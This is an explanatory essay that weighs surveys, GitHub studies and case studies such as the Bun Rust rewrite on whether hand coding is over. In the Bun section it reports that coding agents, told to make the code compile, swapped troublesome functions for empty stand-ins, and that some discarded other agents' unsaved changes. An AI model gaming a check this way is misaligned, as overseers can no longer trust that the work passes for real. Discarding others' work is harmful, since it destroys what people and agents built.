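# Is traditional coding over? What developers on Bluesky said about AI tools, and the evidence

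## What Ars Technica reported and what it can show

AI coding tools write or change software using a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text, including code, and then produces more. Early tools completed a line as the programmer typed, while newer ones take a task described in plain language and return working code. Their spread has started an argument about whether traditional coding, which means writing and editing code by hand, is over.

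In early 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica reported what developers on Bluesky (programmers who use the social network, not the company's staff) thought of these tools. Most said the tools work, and one said he had built in two weeks a feature that would previously have taken a year. This account relies on a summary of the article, not its full text. Search listings give the title as "Developers say AI coding tools work—and that's precisely what worries them", so people who found the tools effective were apparently also uneasy about them. The listings date the article 30 January 2026, though summaries place it in February.

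### How a change reaches users, and what the tools do

A change to a program goes through several stages before anyone benefits from it, and a tool that speeds up one stage may not speed up the next. The developer first edits the code and saves the edits as a commit, a labelled bundle of changes in the project's history. The developer then submits one or more commits as a pull request, a proposal to add those changes to the main project. In code review, a person or tool other than the author checks the proposal, and automated tests usually run at about the same time. If all goes well, the change joins the main project. Users get it only with the next release, a version of the program that the team packages for them.

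Autocomplete, the earliest kind of AI coding tool, only suggests the next few lines, which the programmer accepts, corrects or ignores. A coding agent takes a task in plain language, reads the project, writes code, runs tests and revises its work. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes the mechanism as a loop. A program called the harness sends the task to the language model. The model's reply may include requests to use a tool, such as opening or editing a file or running the tests. The harness carries out these requests and sends the results back to the model with everything that came before. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and can try again, which autocomplete cannot do. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete.

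How closely a person supervises an agent depends largely on its settings. The developer can approve each action and interrupt when the agent goes wrong, or the agent can work alone from a bug report and later submit a finished pull request. When Robbes and colleagues began their study in early 2025, agents were weaker and developers supervised them closely. Agents began working alone later, as the models improved, but this was still the exception at work in 2026, according to *Agents on a leash* (2026) from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers.

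The model inside an agent matters most for what the agent can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figures for that winter's leading models, both from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at tasks of around five hours. Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later, had the same success rate at tasks of about twelve hours. The second estimate is uncertain because METR had few tasks that long, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take it literally but still concluded that forecasts made in January, with a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, already looked much too low in March.

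By December 2026 the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account of the same update, reports that the models' judgment lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The Bluesky developers were therefore talking about tools that are now well out of date. Their view that the tools work has become easier to defend, but any complaint from that January about what the tools could not do needs checking again.

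### Three claims that are easy to run together

Most of the Bluesky developers said that the tools work, and one said that a feature took two weeks instead of a year. Neither claim shows that traditional coding is over.

Developers can truthfully say that a tool works if it is useful to them for something. That could be a developer who has an agent write the tests and repetitive parts of a program but writes the difficult core by hand, or one who has not typed a line of code in months. We can't tell from the statement which of them is typical.

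The two-week feature is better evidence of a large gain, but it concerns one man and one piece of work, and people are more likely to mention their best case than a typical one. The year is a guess at how long the work would have taken under other conditions, so at most one of the two numbers behind the implied 26-to-one ratio was measured. "Built" is also vague, since it could mean code that ran on his machine, a change that had passed review, or a release to users.

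A developer was also present throughout. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, and the best models that winter completed about half of the METR tasks that take an expert five to twelve hours. Those tasks differ from building a feature in a real product, but on those figures he could hardly have handed the whole job to an agent at once. More likely, he split it into pieces and directed the agent through them. We don't know whether he typed any of the code himself, which is what matters for the question about traditional coding.

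Saying that coding is "over" could mean that developers no longer type code, or it could make the much bigger claim that software no longer needs anyone who can read and repair code. A team could stop typing code entirely and still depend on the one member who notices during review that an agent has misunderstood the task. To show that typing is finished, hand-written code would have to fall to almost nothing in every kind of software, including old systems. To show that the skill is finished, programs would have to stay reliable for years while maintained by people who cannot read them, and coding agents only came into wide use in 2025.

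### What answers from one network can show

Answers gathered on a single social network are good evidence that a view exists, since one sincere respondent is enough to show that. If the title is a fair description, the Bluesky answers show that some developers worry about the tools because they rate them highly, so unease about AI coding does not have to come from people who think the tools are bad.

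The replies can't establish how common a view is among developers in general, because people with something to say answer more readily. Suppose that 40% of all developers think the tools work, and that they are three times as likely as the rest to reply to a question about it. Two-thirds of the replies will then be favourable, and a reporter could correctly write that most respondents said the tools work. If the sceptics are three times as likely to reply instead, the favourable share will be 18%. Collecting ten thousand replies instead of a hundred would not change either figure. Correcting for the difference would require knowing how Bluesky's programmers differ from programmers elsewhere, and which of them chose to reply.

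### Larger surveys from the same year

The large survey closest in date to the article is reported in JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026). JetBrains, which makes programming software and sells its own AI coding tools, surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026, the same month as the article. It found that 90% regularly used at least one AI tool at work, and that 74% used a specialised tool rather than only a general chatbot.

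JetBrains recruited respondents mostly through Instagram advertisements that did not mention AI, to avoid favouring enthusiasts or sceptics, and used a local platform in China. About 16% of the responses came from its own research panel. It then weighted the answers by region, coding experience and familiarity with JetBrains products. Weighting corrects only for imbalances in the traits measured, and people who click on an advertisement and complete a survey about their tools may still differ from those who don't. Even so, with a survey figure of 90%, it is hard to imagine that the true share is below half. The Bluesky answers were probably not misleading on the modest point that most developers were using AI tools by January 2026.

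The State of Web Dev AI survey has a more obvious problem. Its name tells developers that it is about AI, and those who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to fill it in, as the survey's introduction, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, acknowledges. The organiser, Greif (2026), told a conference in June, in *The State of AI for Web Development*, that the survey ran for the second time early in 2026. That edition collected data from 7,258 developers. According to the same beSpacific source, the average share of AI-generated code among respondents doubled in a year, from 28% to 56%. Greif, in *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, puts the later figure at 54% and adds that the share who use AI "constantly" to write or rework code rose from 11% to 21%. The two-point discrepancy matters little compared with the possible bias. The rise is more believable than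 the level, because similar people presumably answered in both years, although the keenest AI users may also have become more willing to answer.

JetBrains ran another survey between May and July, of more than 15,000 professional developers. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. The earlier 90% figure was for a less demanding measure. The share of developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had risen from 18% in January to 39%.

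The same survey comes closest to measuring whether people still write code by hand. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) asked developers how they had produced the previous month's work code. On average, developers said that agents had written about 47% of it entirely, that they had written about 38% themselves with some AI help, and that they had written about 27% with no AI at all. (The averages add up to more than 100% because people chose ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints.) About 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code, and one in five wrote nothing without AI. So nine in ten used agents every week, while roughly a quarter of the code was still written entirely by hand. Both findings are compatible with the claim that "the tools work".

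AI use also varied by type of software. Developers who mainly use JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages of the web, attributed 54% to 55% of their code to agents. That is very close to the State of Web Dev AI figure. Since JetBrains recruited quite differently, the match suggests the web survey was less skewed than its organiser feared, but this is only a rough check because the two surveys asked different questions in different months. Programmers in C and C++, which are common in operating systems and devices, still wrote 38% of their code without any AI.

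Stack Overflow's annual survey, published in October, gives more detail on what developers mean when they approve of AI tools. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 62% were favourable to AI, but the most common position on trust, held by 48%, was to trust the output when it is easy to verify (Stack Overflow, 2026). Only 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions. AI users mostly had it generate code in areas they already knew (67%) or find bugs (61%), and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

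This sample has its own bias. Respondents volunteer, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Frequent visitors to the site are therefore more likely to take part. They may rely on AI somewhat less than other developers, because an AI answer often replaces a visit, but that is a guess.

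### What GitHub records add

All of these figures are self-reported by developers. Agents also leave traces in the projects they work on, such as instruction files or a credit line in a commit. Robbes and colleagues searched for these traces in 128,018 public GitHub projects. They included only projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, which excludes most abandoned experiments. On 21 February 2026, between 22% and 29% of the projects showed agent use. The same team's earlier estimate, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025.

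The gap between a quarter of projects and 90% of developers exists partly because the two figures count different things. A developer who uses AI at work may also maintain an old public project without ever using an agent on it. Autocomplete leaves no marks, and developers can switch off the marks that agents leave. False positives seem to be rare. The team checked about 400 each of the flagged files, commits and pull requests by hand and found very few clear mistakes. But a single instruction file is enough for a project to count, so the percentage measures how many projects have tried agents, not how much code the agents wrote.

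For *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) ran the same search in early April on 12,794 projects started after the end of August 2025. They found agent use in 72% to 76% of these projects, compared with 26% to 33% of the older projects by that date. Among projects with both agent files and agent commits, agents contributed to more than a fifth of the commits in 52% of the new projects and 26% of the older ones. However, many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, and one would expect their makers to use agents.

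## The case that writing code by hand is over

Some well-known developers say they have stopped writing code themselves, and a few expect everyone else to follow. Wide use of agents doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped writing code.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI had produced all his code for more than two months. "I don't even make small edits by hand," he said in the post, which Fortune (2026) reported the day before the Ars Technica article. He had shipped 22 pull requests the previous day and 27 the day before that. In September David Fowler, an engineer who has spent 18 years at Microsoft, made a more general claim on X, as Windows Latest (2026) reported: "Typing code is absolutely over."

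Paul Dix, founder and chief technology officer of the database company InfluxData, goes further in *The end of programming* (Dix, 2026), arguing that writing code manually and having other people review it is "headed for extinction". At the very least, he thinks agents will produce so much useful software that hand-written software will be a small part of it. He predicts that people will judge the finished program, but most of its code "won't have been written or even read by humans". He expects much of the new software to be terrible and some of it to be well engineered.

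Cherny and Fowler both work for companies that sell coding agents. Dix's company sells databases, so he has less to gain from the claim.

### Three meanings of "over"

The most modest version of this argument is that people will stop typing code. TechSpot took Fowler to mean that developers will spend more time on design, requirements and review, as did Leong (2026) in *Microsoft Engineer Declares Era Of Typing Code Is 'Absolutely Over'*. GitHub Next, the research group at Microsoft-owned GitHub, advertises a talk on why typing code is obsolete and why teams must learn to curate what agents write.

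Dix makes the stronger claim that people will mostly not read code either. They would still decide what to build and how its main parts fit together, then check the result by running it. Typing less may lead to reading less. If Cherny worked a ten-hour day, his 22 pull requests would leave about 27 minutes for each, including the time to describe the task. Dix draws a similar inference from posts on X by developers at Anthropic and OpenAI. He reasons that they can't be closely reviewing hundreds of pull requests a week, so they must be putting their effort into instructions and automatic checks.

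None of these developers makes the most extreme claim, that software will not need people at all. In Dix's own examples, he lays out the architecture and supervises the work.

### How the argument goes

Dix's case comes down to four steps:

1. Agents can turn a plain-language description into working code.
2. They do it faster and more cheaply than people.
3. Checking what a program does can replace writing its code and, on the stronger version, reading it.
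4. People will therefore write code by hand only in exceptional cases.

Dix used a private copy of InfluxDB, his company's database, to test whether agents can work from a description. He first asked for a way to make its data available in Iceberg, a public format for large tables. He settled the requirements and rough design, then had Claude Fable 5 direct other agents and trigger code reviews. It had a working version after 14 hours. He then told it to test the feature with two existing programs that read Iceberg data, and it found and fixed a few bugs. His other project, a system for copying data from many small databases to a central one, mostly worked after 28 hours. The agent then installed it on test servers, watched the logs and fixed what failed.

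These are large features, with thousands of lines of code for Iceberg alone, and Dix wrote a design rather than a program. But he has shipped neither and wouldn't call them ready for production. He says a working prototype keeps improving as agents test and use it. That may be true, but neither project has reached the point where customers would depend on it. He also doesn't estimate how long either would have taken by hand, so the projects are better evidence of what agents can do than of how much time they save.

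Dix did both projects on an ordinary subscription, although he had to wait a week between them for his allowance to renew. He says that running agents continuously until the features were solid would cost more than his company can afford. So the cost of agent-written code depends heavily on how much checking the agents have to do.

METR (2026) offers some support for the argument, having found that a growing share of developers would not do half their work without AI, even when paid. But JetBrains' summer survey showed that writing code by hand is not yet the exception for most developers. That is consistent with Dix's view that staff at the leading AI companies work about a year ahead of everyone else.

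### One developer, 11 days and a million lines

Dix's main example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, started it in the language Zig, and by 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Zig requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and their mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents translated the whole program in 11 days in May. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was using his employer's model, a version of Claude Fable 5 not yet available to the public.

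Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a translation guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were together producing about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

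The agents next worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Early on, agents disrupted each other's work by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He dealt with these problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than fixing the code himself. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the rewrite on 14 May, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. It contained 6,778 commits and added about a million lines. At Anthropic's list prices, the model use up to the merge would have cost around $165,000.

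Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for the model's maker, though few people are better placed to make this estimate. On his numbers, the agents were cheaper if such an engineer costs more than $55,000 a year, which is far below what experienced engineers earn in the United States. The comparison leaves out Sumner's own time and everything after the merge. It is also partly hypothetical, because he says the team would never have spent a year on this. Without agents, they would have kept Zig and continued fixing bugs one at a time.

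The rewrite reached users through Claude Code, which has run on it since a version released on 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. The regular release, Bun 1.4, followed in August, about three months after the merge. By July, Sumner had counted 128 old bugs that the new version fixed and 19 regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all of which the team had repaired. So the million lines work, but the 11 days cover only the time from starting the translation to merging it.

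### Why Bun was unusually easy to check

Unlike most people who ask for software, Sumner could point to a finished copy of it. The Zig program already defined what the Rust program should do in every situation, including those nobody had written down. He also told the agents to copy its structure closely and leave improvements for later, so they had few design decisions to make.

Checking was easier for the same reason. Bun's tests were a very good oracle, which is what programmers call a reliable source of right answers. They were written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so the team could run the same tests on the old and new versions. On one platform the tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Each failure gave an agent something specific to fix, and Sumner knew he could stop when all the tests passed. A team inventing a new feature has to write the tests as well, and it can get those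 wrong.

Even these tests missed some bugs. Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line in the Zig program checked a result and also performed a necessary update. The agents translated it into a Rust check that the compiler removes from release versions, so the update disappeared too, although the program still worked in debug versions.

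Dix knows the objection that an oracle made the job simple, but thinks it undersells what happened. He argues that agents can keep refining even very complex software until it works, provided a team can build a good system for checking it and gives proper direction. Bun met the first condition because its developers had spent years building the tests. It shows what agents can do once such tests exist, but not how easily a team can create them for something new. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two, so languages no longer lock projects in. They might still lock in a project with few tests.

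It also mattered that Sumner, who directed the rewrite, had written the original program. Willison (2026) called the rewrite "extremely sophisticated". Sumner read a lot of the Rust code next to the Zig code and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. He can't have read all of it, since a million lines in 11 days is more than 60 a minute around the clock. Bun is therefore strong evidence that a large project can be done without people typing the code, and some evidence that it can be done without anyone reading all of it, but it doesn't support the idea that this project could have been done without Sumner.

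### What Anthropic's share of code does not measure

Bun is one project, but Anthropic has published figures for the whole company. In an October filing ahead of its public share sale, it reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that the same filing puts the average amount of code each engineer contributed per day between July and September at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

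Montoro points out that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Claude's share depends on what is counted. Earlier in the year, The Decoder reported that Anthropic put it at more than 80% of the code entering its main products, and at more than 90% when scripts and experiments were included. The filing also leaves out how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits.

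A high share does not prove that people type less. Suppose that both of Anthropic's figures count lines and Claude's share was exactly 90%. The remaining 10% of 45 times as much code would be 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. Hand-written code would have fallen below its 2024 level only if Claude's share exceeded about 98%. It may well have, since that is consistent with "more than 90%" and Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review. But the evidence that they have stopped typing comes from statements like Cherny's.

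The share also doesn't measure how useful the code is. In a post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very little value. A reader objected that developers at good companies remain responsible for the quality of what they submit. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times the code would still imply that a researcher's output had more than doubled, provided that each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

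*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that outside evaluators from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Better models also require computing power and successful experiments, so nobody should expect progress to rise in step with code, but a doubling is still far less than a 45-fold increase.

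The share doesn't show who made the decisions. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction. About 90% of the work involved Claude doing large pieces under close human direction. At the company where the case that writing code by hand is over is strongest, people had mostly stopped typing code themselves but were still directing most of the work.

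### Is an agent like a compiler?

Programmers have given up ways of writing code before. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how they first connected circuits by hand, then entered binary code by flipping switches. Assembly language replaced the binary with short readable commands, each still close to a single step of the machine. Languages such as Fortran and COBOL then let people write at a higher level, using a program called a compiler to translate their code into machine instructions. Very few programmers write assembly today, and most never look at what their compiler produces. If agents are the next stage, programmers will write plain-language requests instead of today's code, and hardly anyone will need to read the code itself.

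The comparison with compilers has a weak point. Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because it preserves a meaning that they have already stated precisely. The rules of a programming language fix what each statement means. A compiler can produce many different sequences of machine instructions from the same program, but they must all do what the program specifies, except in cases that the language leaves undefined.

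A request in English usually leaves much unstated. If a shop asks an agent to let customers delete their accounts, the agent has to decide whether to erase the data at once or keep it for a month in case someone changes their mind. It also has to decide what to do with old invoices and orders still in the post. It may make different choices on another day. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard, a developer who favours working with agents, describes the change in much the same way. He makes every choice himself when he writes a web page by hand, but with an agent he delegates most of them and verifies the result.

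This makes Bun a poor test of the comparison. The agents on that project started from half a million lines of Zig, which is as precise as anything a compiler receives. Dix's data-copying system is closer to the shop's request, since he gave the agent an architecture and some examples and left the details to it.

The best reply is that people can settle the open choices afterwards. The shop's owner tries the feature, notices the invoices have gone and asks for them back. The agent restores them and adds a test, so that later changes can't remove them without someone noticing. In *Fragments*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026), who is not the Microsoft engineer, quotes a developer who thinks this kind of checking now decides which teams do well. A team that can produce and check five versions in an afternoon will beat one that produces a single version and waits a week for feedback. Customers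 who hire human programmers also make vague requests and rarely read the code.

That reply rebuts the claim that vague requests make agents unusable. It is a weaker reason to stop reading code, because trying out a program reveals only the choices that someone thinks to test. The owner will soon spot a missing invoice, but may not discover for years that "deleted" addresses are still in a backup. Checking also takes people's time. Fowler (2026), in an earlier *Fragments*, reports research in which engineers had moved from creating code towards directing AI, judging its output and correcting it.

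### Friction inside companies

Figures from GitHub show a steep rise in the amount of code since 2025, but Dix concedes that most of it probably comes from side projects, internal experiments and tools that people make for themselves. He writes that in most companies, developers still face considerable friction when they try to ship even twice as much to the products that bring in the money, let alone ten or a hundred times as much.

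If he is right, hand-written code could become a tiny share of the world's software with little change to the programs that businesses depend on. That would fit his milder prediction, that agents will produce far more code than all other sources, but it would not show that writing code by hand is dying out.

Some of the friction that Dix treats as an obstacle may be useful. The developer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison (2026) quotes, gives the example of changing another team's storage system. Before agents, he usually had to read that team's code, ask its members questions and perhaps consult others who relied on it. He thinks much of the delay was waste, but that some of it maintained a shared understanding of how the system worked and why. An agent can make the same change without any of those conversations and without anyone having to learn how the system works.

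## The case for keeping a programmer in charge of the code

Many developers accept that agents produce working code but still want a programmer in charge of it. Some like the tools, as long as a competent person specifies the work, limits what the agent may do and checks the result. Others think heavy use is harmful even when the code works, because communities stop understanding their own software and programmers lose work they value.

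### What supervised use requires

In *Agentic Programming*, Martin Fowler (2026) accepts that developers increasingly don't type code. He distinguishes vibe coding, in which people forget that the code exists, from agentic programming, in which they care about the code and often review it in detail. Supporters of supervised use can therefore agree with David Fowler of Microsoft that typing code is over, but they disagree with Dix, who expects people to stop reading most code as well.

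Dave Thomas, co-founder of the publisher Pragmatic Bookshelf, argues in *It Still Takes a Programmer* that typing was never the main part of the job. He compares a programmer to a book editor, who takes an author's good but disorganized ideas and cuts, rearranges and polishes them for readers. He finds AI good at local problems but poor at keeping track of the whole program, so a person still has to do the editing. He also thinks old habits, such as writing small functions, choosing clear names and keeping parts independent of each other, help AI agents as much as people.

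*The Death of the Software Craftsman* (2026), by a developer with 30 years' experience, takes the opposite view of those habits. It argues that they exist only so that a person can understand a system well enough to change it safely, and that hardly anyone would need them if a tool could correctly change any system, however messy. The factual disagreement is over whether agents do worse in messy code. Thomas says he has been experimenting and is convinced that they do, but his essay gives no results.

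LLVM, the compiler toolkit behind Rust and many other languages, lets contributors use any tool they like, but its *AI Tool Use Policy* requires them to read and review everything the tool generates before asking anyone else to look at it. They count as the author, must label substantial AI-generated content and should be able to answer questions about it. LLVM forbids agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains some build files. Its reasoning is mostly that AI has made changes easier to generate but not easier to review, so a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time its maintainers spend on it.

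The case for supervision depends on three factual premises. The first is that agents still make mistakes that nobody would notice just by running the program, as happened in places in the Bun rewrite despite its very thorough tests. The second is that a competent person can find enough of those mistakes by reading the code. The third is that this person will keep reading even when the agent is usually right.

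The case also rests on a moral premise about who should answer for bugs, which evidence of how often they occur cannot settle. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, does not object to using code that nobody has read for a personal tool, where bugs hurt only the tool's owner. He calls it grossly irresponsible in software for other people, because those people suffer from the mistakes.

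Finding mistakes by reading code may be harder than it sounds. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that developers need to understand a program better when they work with AI than without it. A developer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail, but a reviewer can approve an agent's change that has passed the tests without understanding it, and may not realise that they don't understand it. Spinellis cites research in which people overestimated how well they understood devices such as can openers and sewing machines. He thinks the same could well apply to code, but the research did not include code review.

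Developers seem to doubt their own understanding of AI-generated code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits when teams worry about this. If Spinellis is right, though, some of the very confident respondents are mistaken.

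### Will people keep reviewing?

Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, disputes the premise that people will keep reading the code. Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote the standard that connects Mastodon with similar social networks, says developers begin by using AI as a fancy autocomplete. Next they let agents explore ideas but write the code themselves, and later they let agents write it and promise to review everything. Eventually they trust the agents and mostly stop reviewing. She compares this to a bobsled run, where the rider may be skilled but can only go one way.

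She argues that developers who use agents are always under pressure to review less, because writing code was never the slow part. Understanding a program and reviewing changes to it take longer, so developers who review everything carefully give up most of an agent's main advantage, which is speed. Lemmer-Webber (2026) was blunter in an August Mastodon post addressed to people who say they will be responsible. She wrote that they won't be able to keep up, so they will slip and "eventually embrace not knowing."

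Her main example is Willison. His rule had been not to commit code to a project unless he could explain to someone else exactly what it did. Slightly more than a year later, in May 2026, he admitted that he no longer reviewed every line, even in software that other people depend on. He says he feels guilty about this, and he sees a risk that each time unreviewed code works, he will become more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

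Willison's account is good evidence because he supports the tools and had publicly committed to reviewing the code. But he is one person, and his explanation differs from Lemmer-Webber's. He says he stopped reviewing because the agents became more reliable at simple jobs, such as fetching data from a database and returning it in a standard format. Skipping review for those jobs may be a sensible use of his time. Lemmer-Webber's argument depends on people also skipping review where mistakes are common or serious, and she offers no figures on that.

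To show how hard it is to review code, Lemmer-Webber cites an experiment from a dissertation by Ka-Ping Yee, who wrote software for a voting machine. Yee and a colleague, David Wagner, planted three bugs in about 100 lines of it, each of which an insider could have used to influence an election. They told expert reviewers where to look but not how many bugs there were. One reviewer, who knew the programming language very well, found two within about 70 minutes. The others found only the easiest, some after four hours, and nobody found the hardest. Together, the reviewers spent about 20 hours. Lemmer-Webber concludes that people have no hope of reviewing everything that agents produce.

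At that pace, one person would need about a century of working days to review the million lines of the Bun rewrite. However, the bugs in Yee's experiment were deliberately subtle, and people had written the program, so the experiment shows that review is a weak check on anyone's code. Teams managed with it before agents existed, but they now have more code to review. A human author has also usually had to think the code through, so review was a second check rather than the only one.

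One reply is to have agents do more of the checking. Nolan Lawson, a web developer, argued for this when responding to comments on his essay *We mourn our craft* (Lawson, 2026). He agreed that Claude wrote a lot of repetitive code, which made work harder for the next agent, but said that using extra agents to review code, find bugs and tidy up had solved much of the problem in his own work. Kerner reports that 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations already relied on agents to review code that those agents had written. Agent review deals with the volume of code, and Lemmer-Webber accepts AI as a way of finding bugs. But it doesn't answer her other objection, that there may be nobody in the community who understands the code.

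### Can a community lose its own software?

Programmers on both sides of this argument refer to *Programming as Theory Building*, a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Peter Naur. He held that programmers' main product is a "theory" of the program, meaning their sense of how it works and why, rather than the code itself. Documents and code capture only part of this theory. A team that lost its code could rewrite it fairly easily, while a new team with the code but not the theory would struggle.

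The loss of conversations that Ronacher describes could let a team lose its theory of the program without noticing. Ronacher points out in *The Tower Keeps Rising* (2026) that an agent can explain any part of the program to whoever asks, so the team keeps building after its shared understanding is gone. He takes no position on whether this is bad.

Lemmer-Webber does think it is bad, and fears that nobody has yet worked out what recovering from it will take. Her factual premises are that heavy use of agents reduces people's understanding, that agents can't replace that understanding, and that the damage will appear later. She also believes that a community ought to understand the software it depends on, a value judgment that doesn't depend on whether the code fails.

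Goedecke replies in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* that large systems were already like this. At big companies, he says, nobody holds the whole program in their head, and everyone works from a partly wrong theory of it. Sometimes everyone who knew a program has left. He has taken over several such programs, starting with one path through the code and working outwards. Useful things such as security updates, legal requirements and colleagues' changes to the code also make a theory harder to maintain. He sees understanding as one value among many, and thinks a company may reasonably trade it for speed. He thinks AI models make a detailed theory harder to build but a partial one quicker to build.

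Hartikainen (2026) answers in *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* that working out how a program behaves doesn't recover the reasoning behind it. Suppose the code for the shop in the earlier example keeps invoices for seven years after a customer deletes an account. A newcomer or an agent can find that out in minutes. But they can't tell from the code whether the law requires seven years or somebody just picked a number, and anyone who wants to shorten the period needs to know. Hartikainen nevertheless agrees with Goedecke that partial understanding is often fine, and is unsure how Naur's idea applies to very large systems.

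Agents can help here by recording the reasons for a decision along with the code, which many human teams never did. But they can only record reasons that somebody gave them. If the agent chose seven years by itself, the shop has no original reason to recover, and an agent asked about it later may offer a plausible explanation that played no part in the choice.

People also rely all the time on code they have never read. Willison gives the example of another team's image-resizing service, where he would read the instructions, try it and look at the code only if something went wrong. He has started to treat agents the same way, but this makes him uncomfortable because the other team has a reputation to protect and can be held to account, while "Claude Code does not have a professional reputation!" If the image service breaks, somebody on the other team probably knows why it works as it does,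 but there may be nobody who knows this about agent code that no one has read.

Goedecke's reply refutes the idea that every programmer must understand everything. It is a weaker answer to the worry that no one will understand a particular part, because the abandoned programs he revived were exceptions in companies full of people who knew the neighbouring systems. It is still unknown how well a team could recover if nobody understood most of its programs.

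### The loss of work that people value

Lawson published *We mourn our craft* on 7 February, a week after the Ars Technica article, and expressed much the same unease as that article's title. "The worst fact about these tools is that they work," he wrote. He expects his generation to be the last to code by hand, and he resents seeing programmers reduced to something like airport security guards, checking the AI's code for anything dangerous. He will miss shaping code himself, fighting a strange bug until two in the morning, and being able to say he made the result.

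Lawson thinks that agents write better code than most programmers, or soon will, and that employers won't keep paying people who work far more slowly by hand. Several readers told him that their own code was still better. But his grief doesn't depend on who is right, and better tools would deepen it.

In *Grief and the AI Split* (2026), Les Orchard, who has worked on the web for over three decades, thinks that agents have exposed an old division between programmers who love the craft and those who mainly want to make a computer do something. The two groups used to be hard to tell apart because both had to write code. Orchard belongs to the second group and still gets the same satisfaction when a program runs. He grieves for the open web and worries about his career, but he doesn't miss typing code. His division explains how two developers can agree on the facts about the tools and still feel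 differently about them.

In *Is the craft dead?* (2026), Hanselman, who has programmed for a living for 35 years, likens the change to the move from assembly language to C. Programmers found new things to be good at after that move, and Orchard says the puzzles in his own work have simply become more abstract. That is reassuring for people who like puzzles of any kind, but less so for people who like writing code in particular and may not enjoy the more abstract work.

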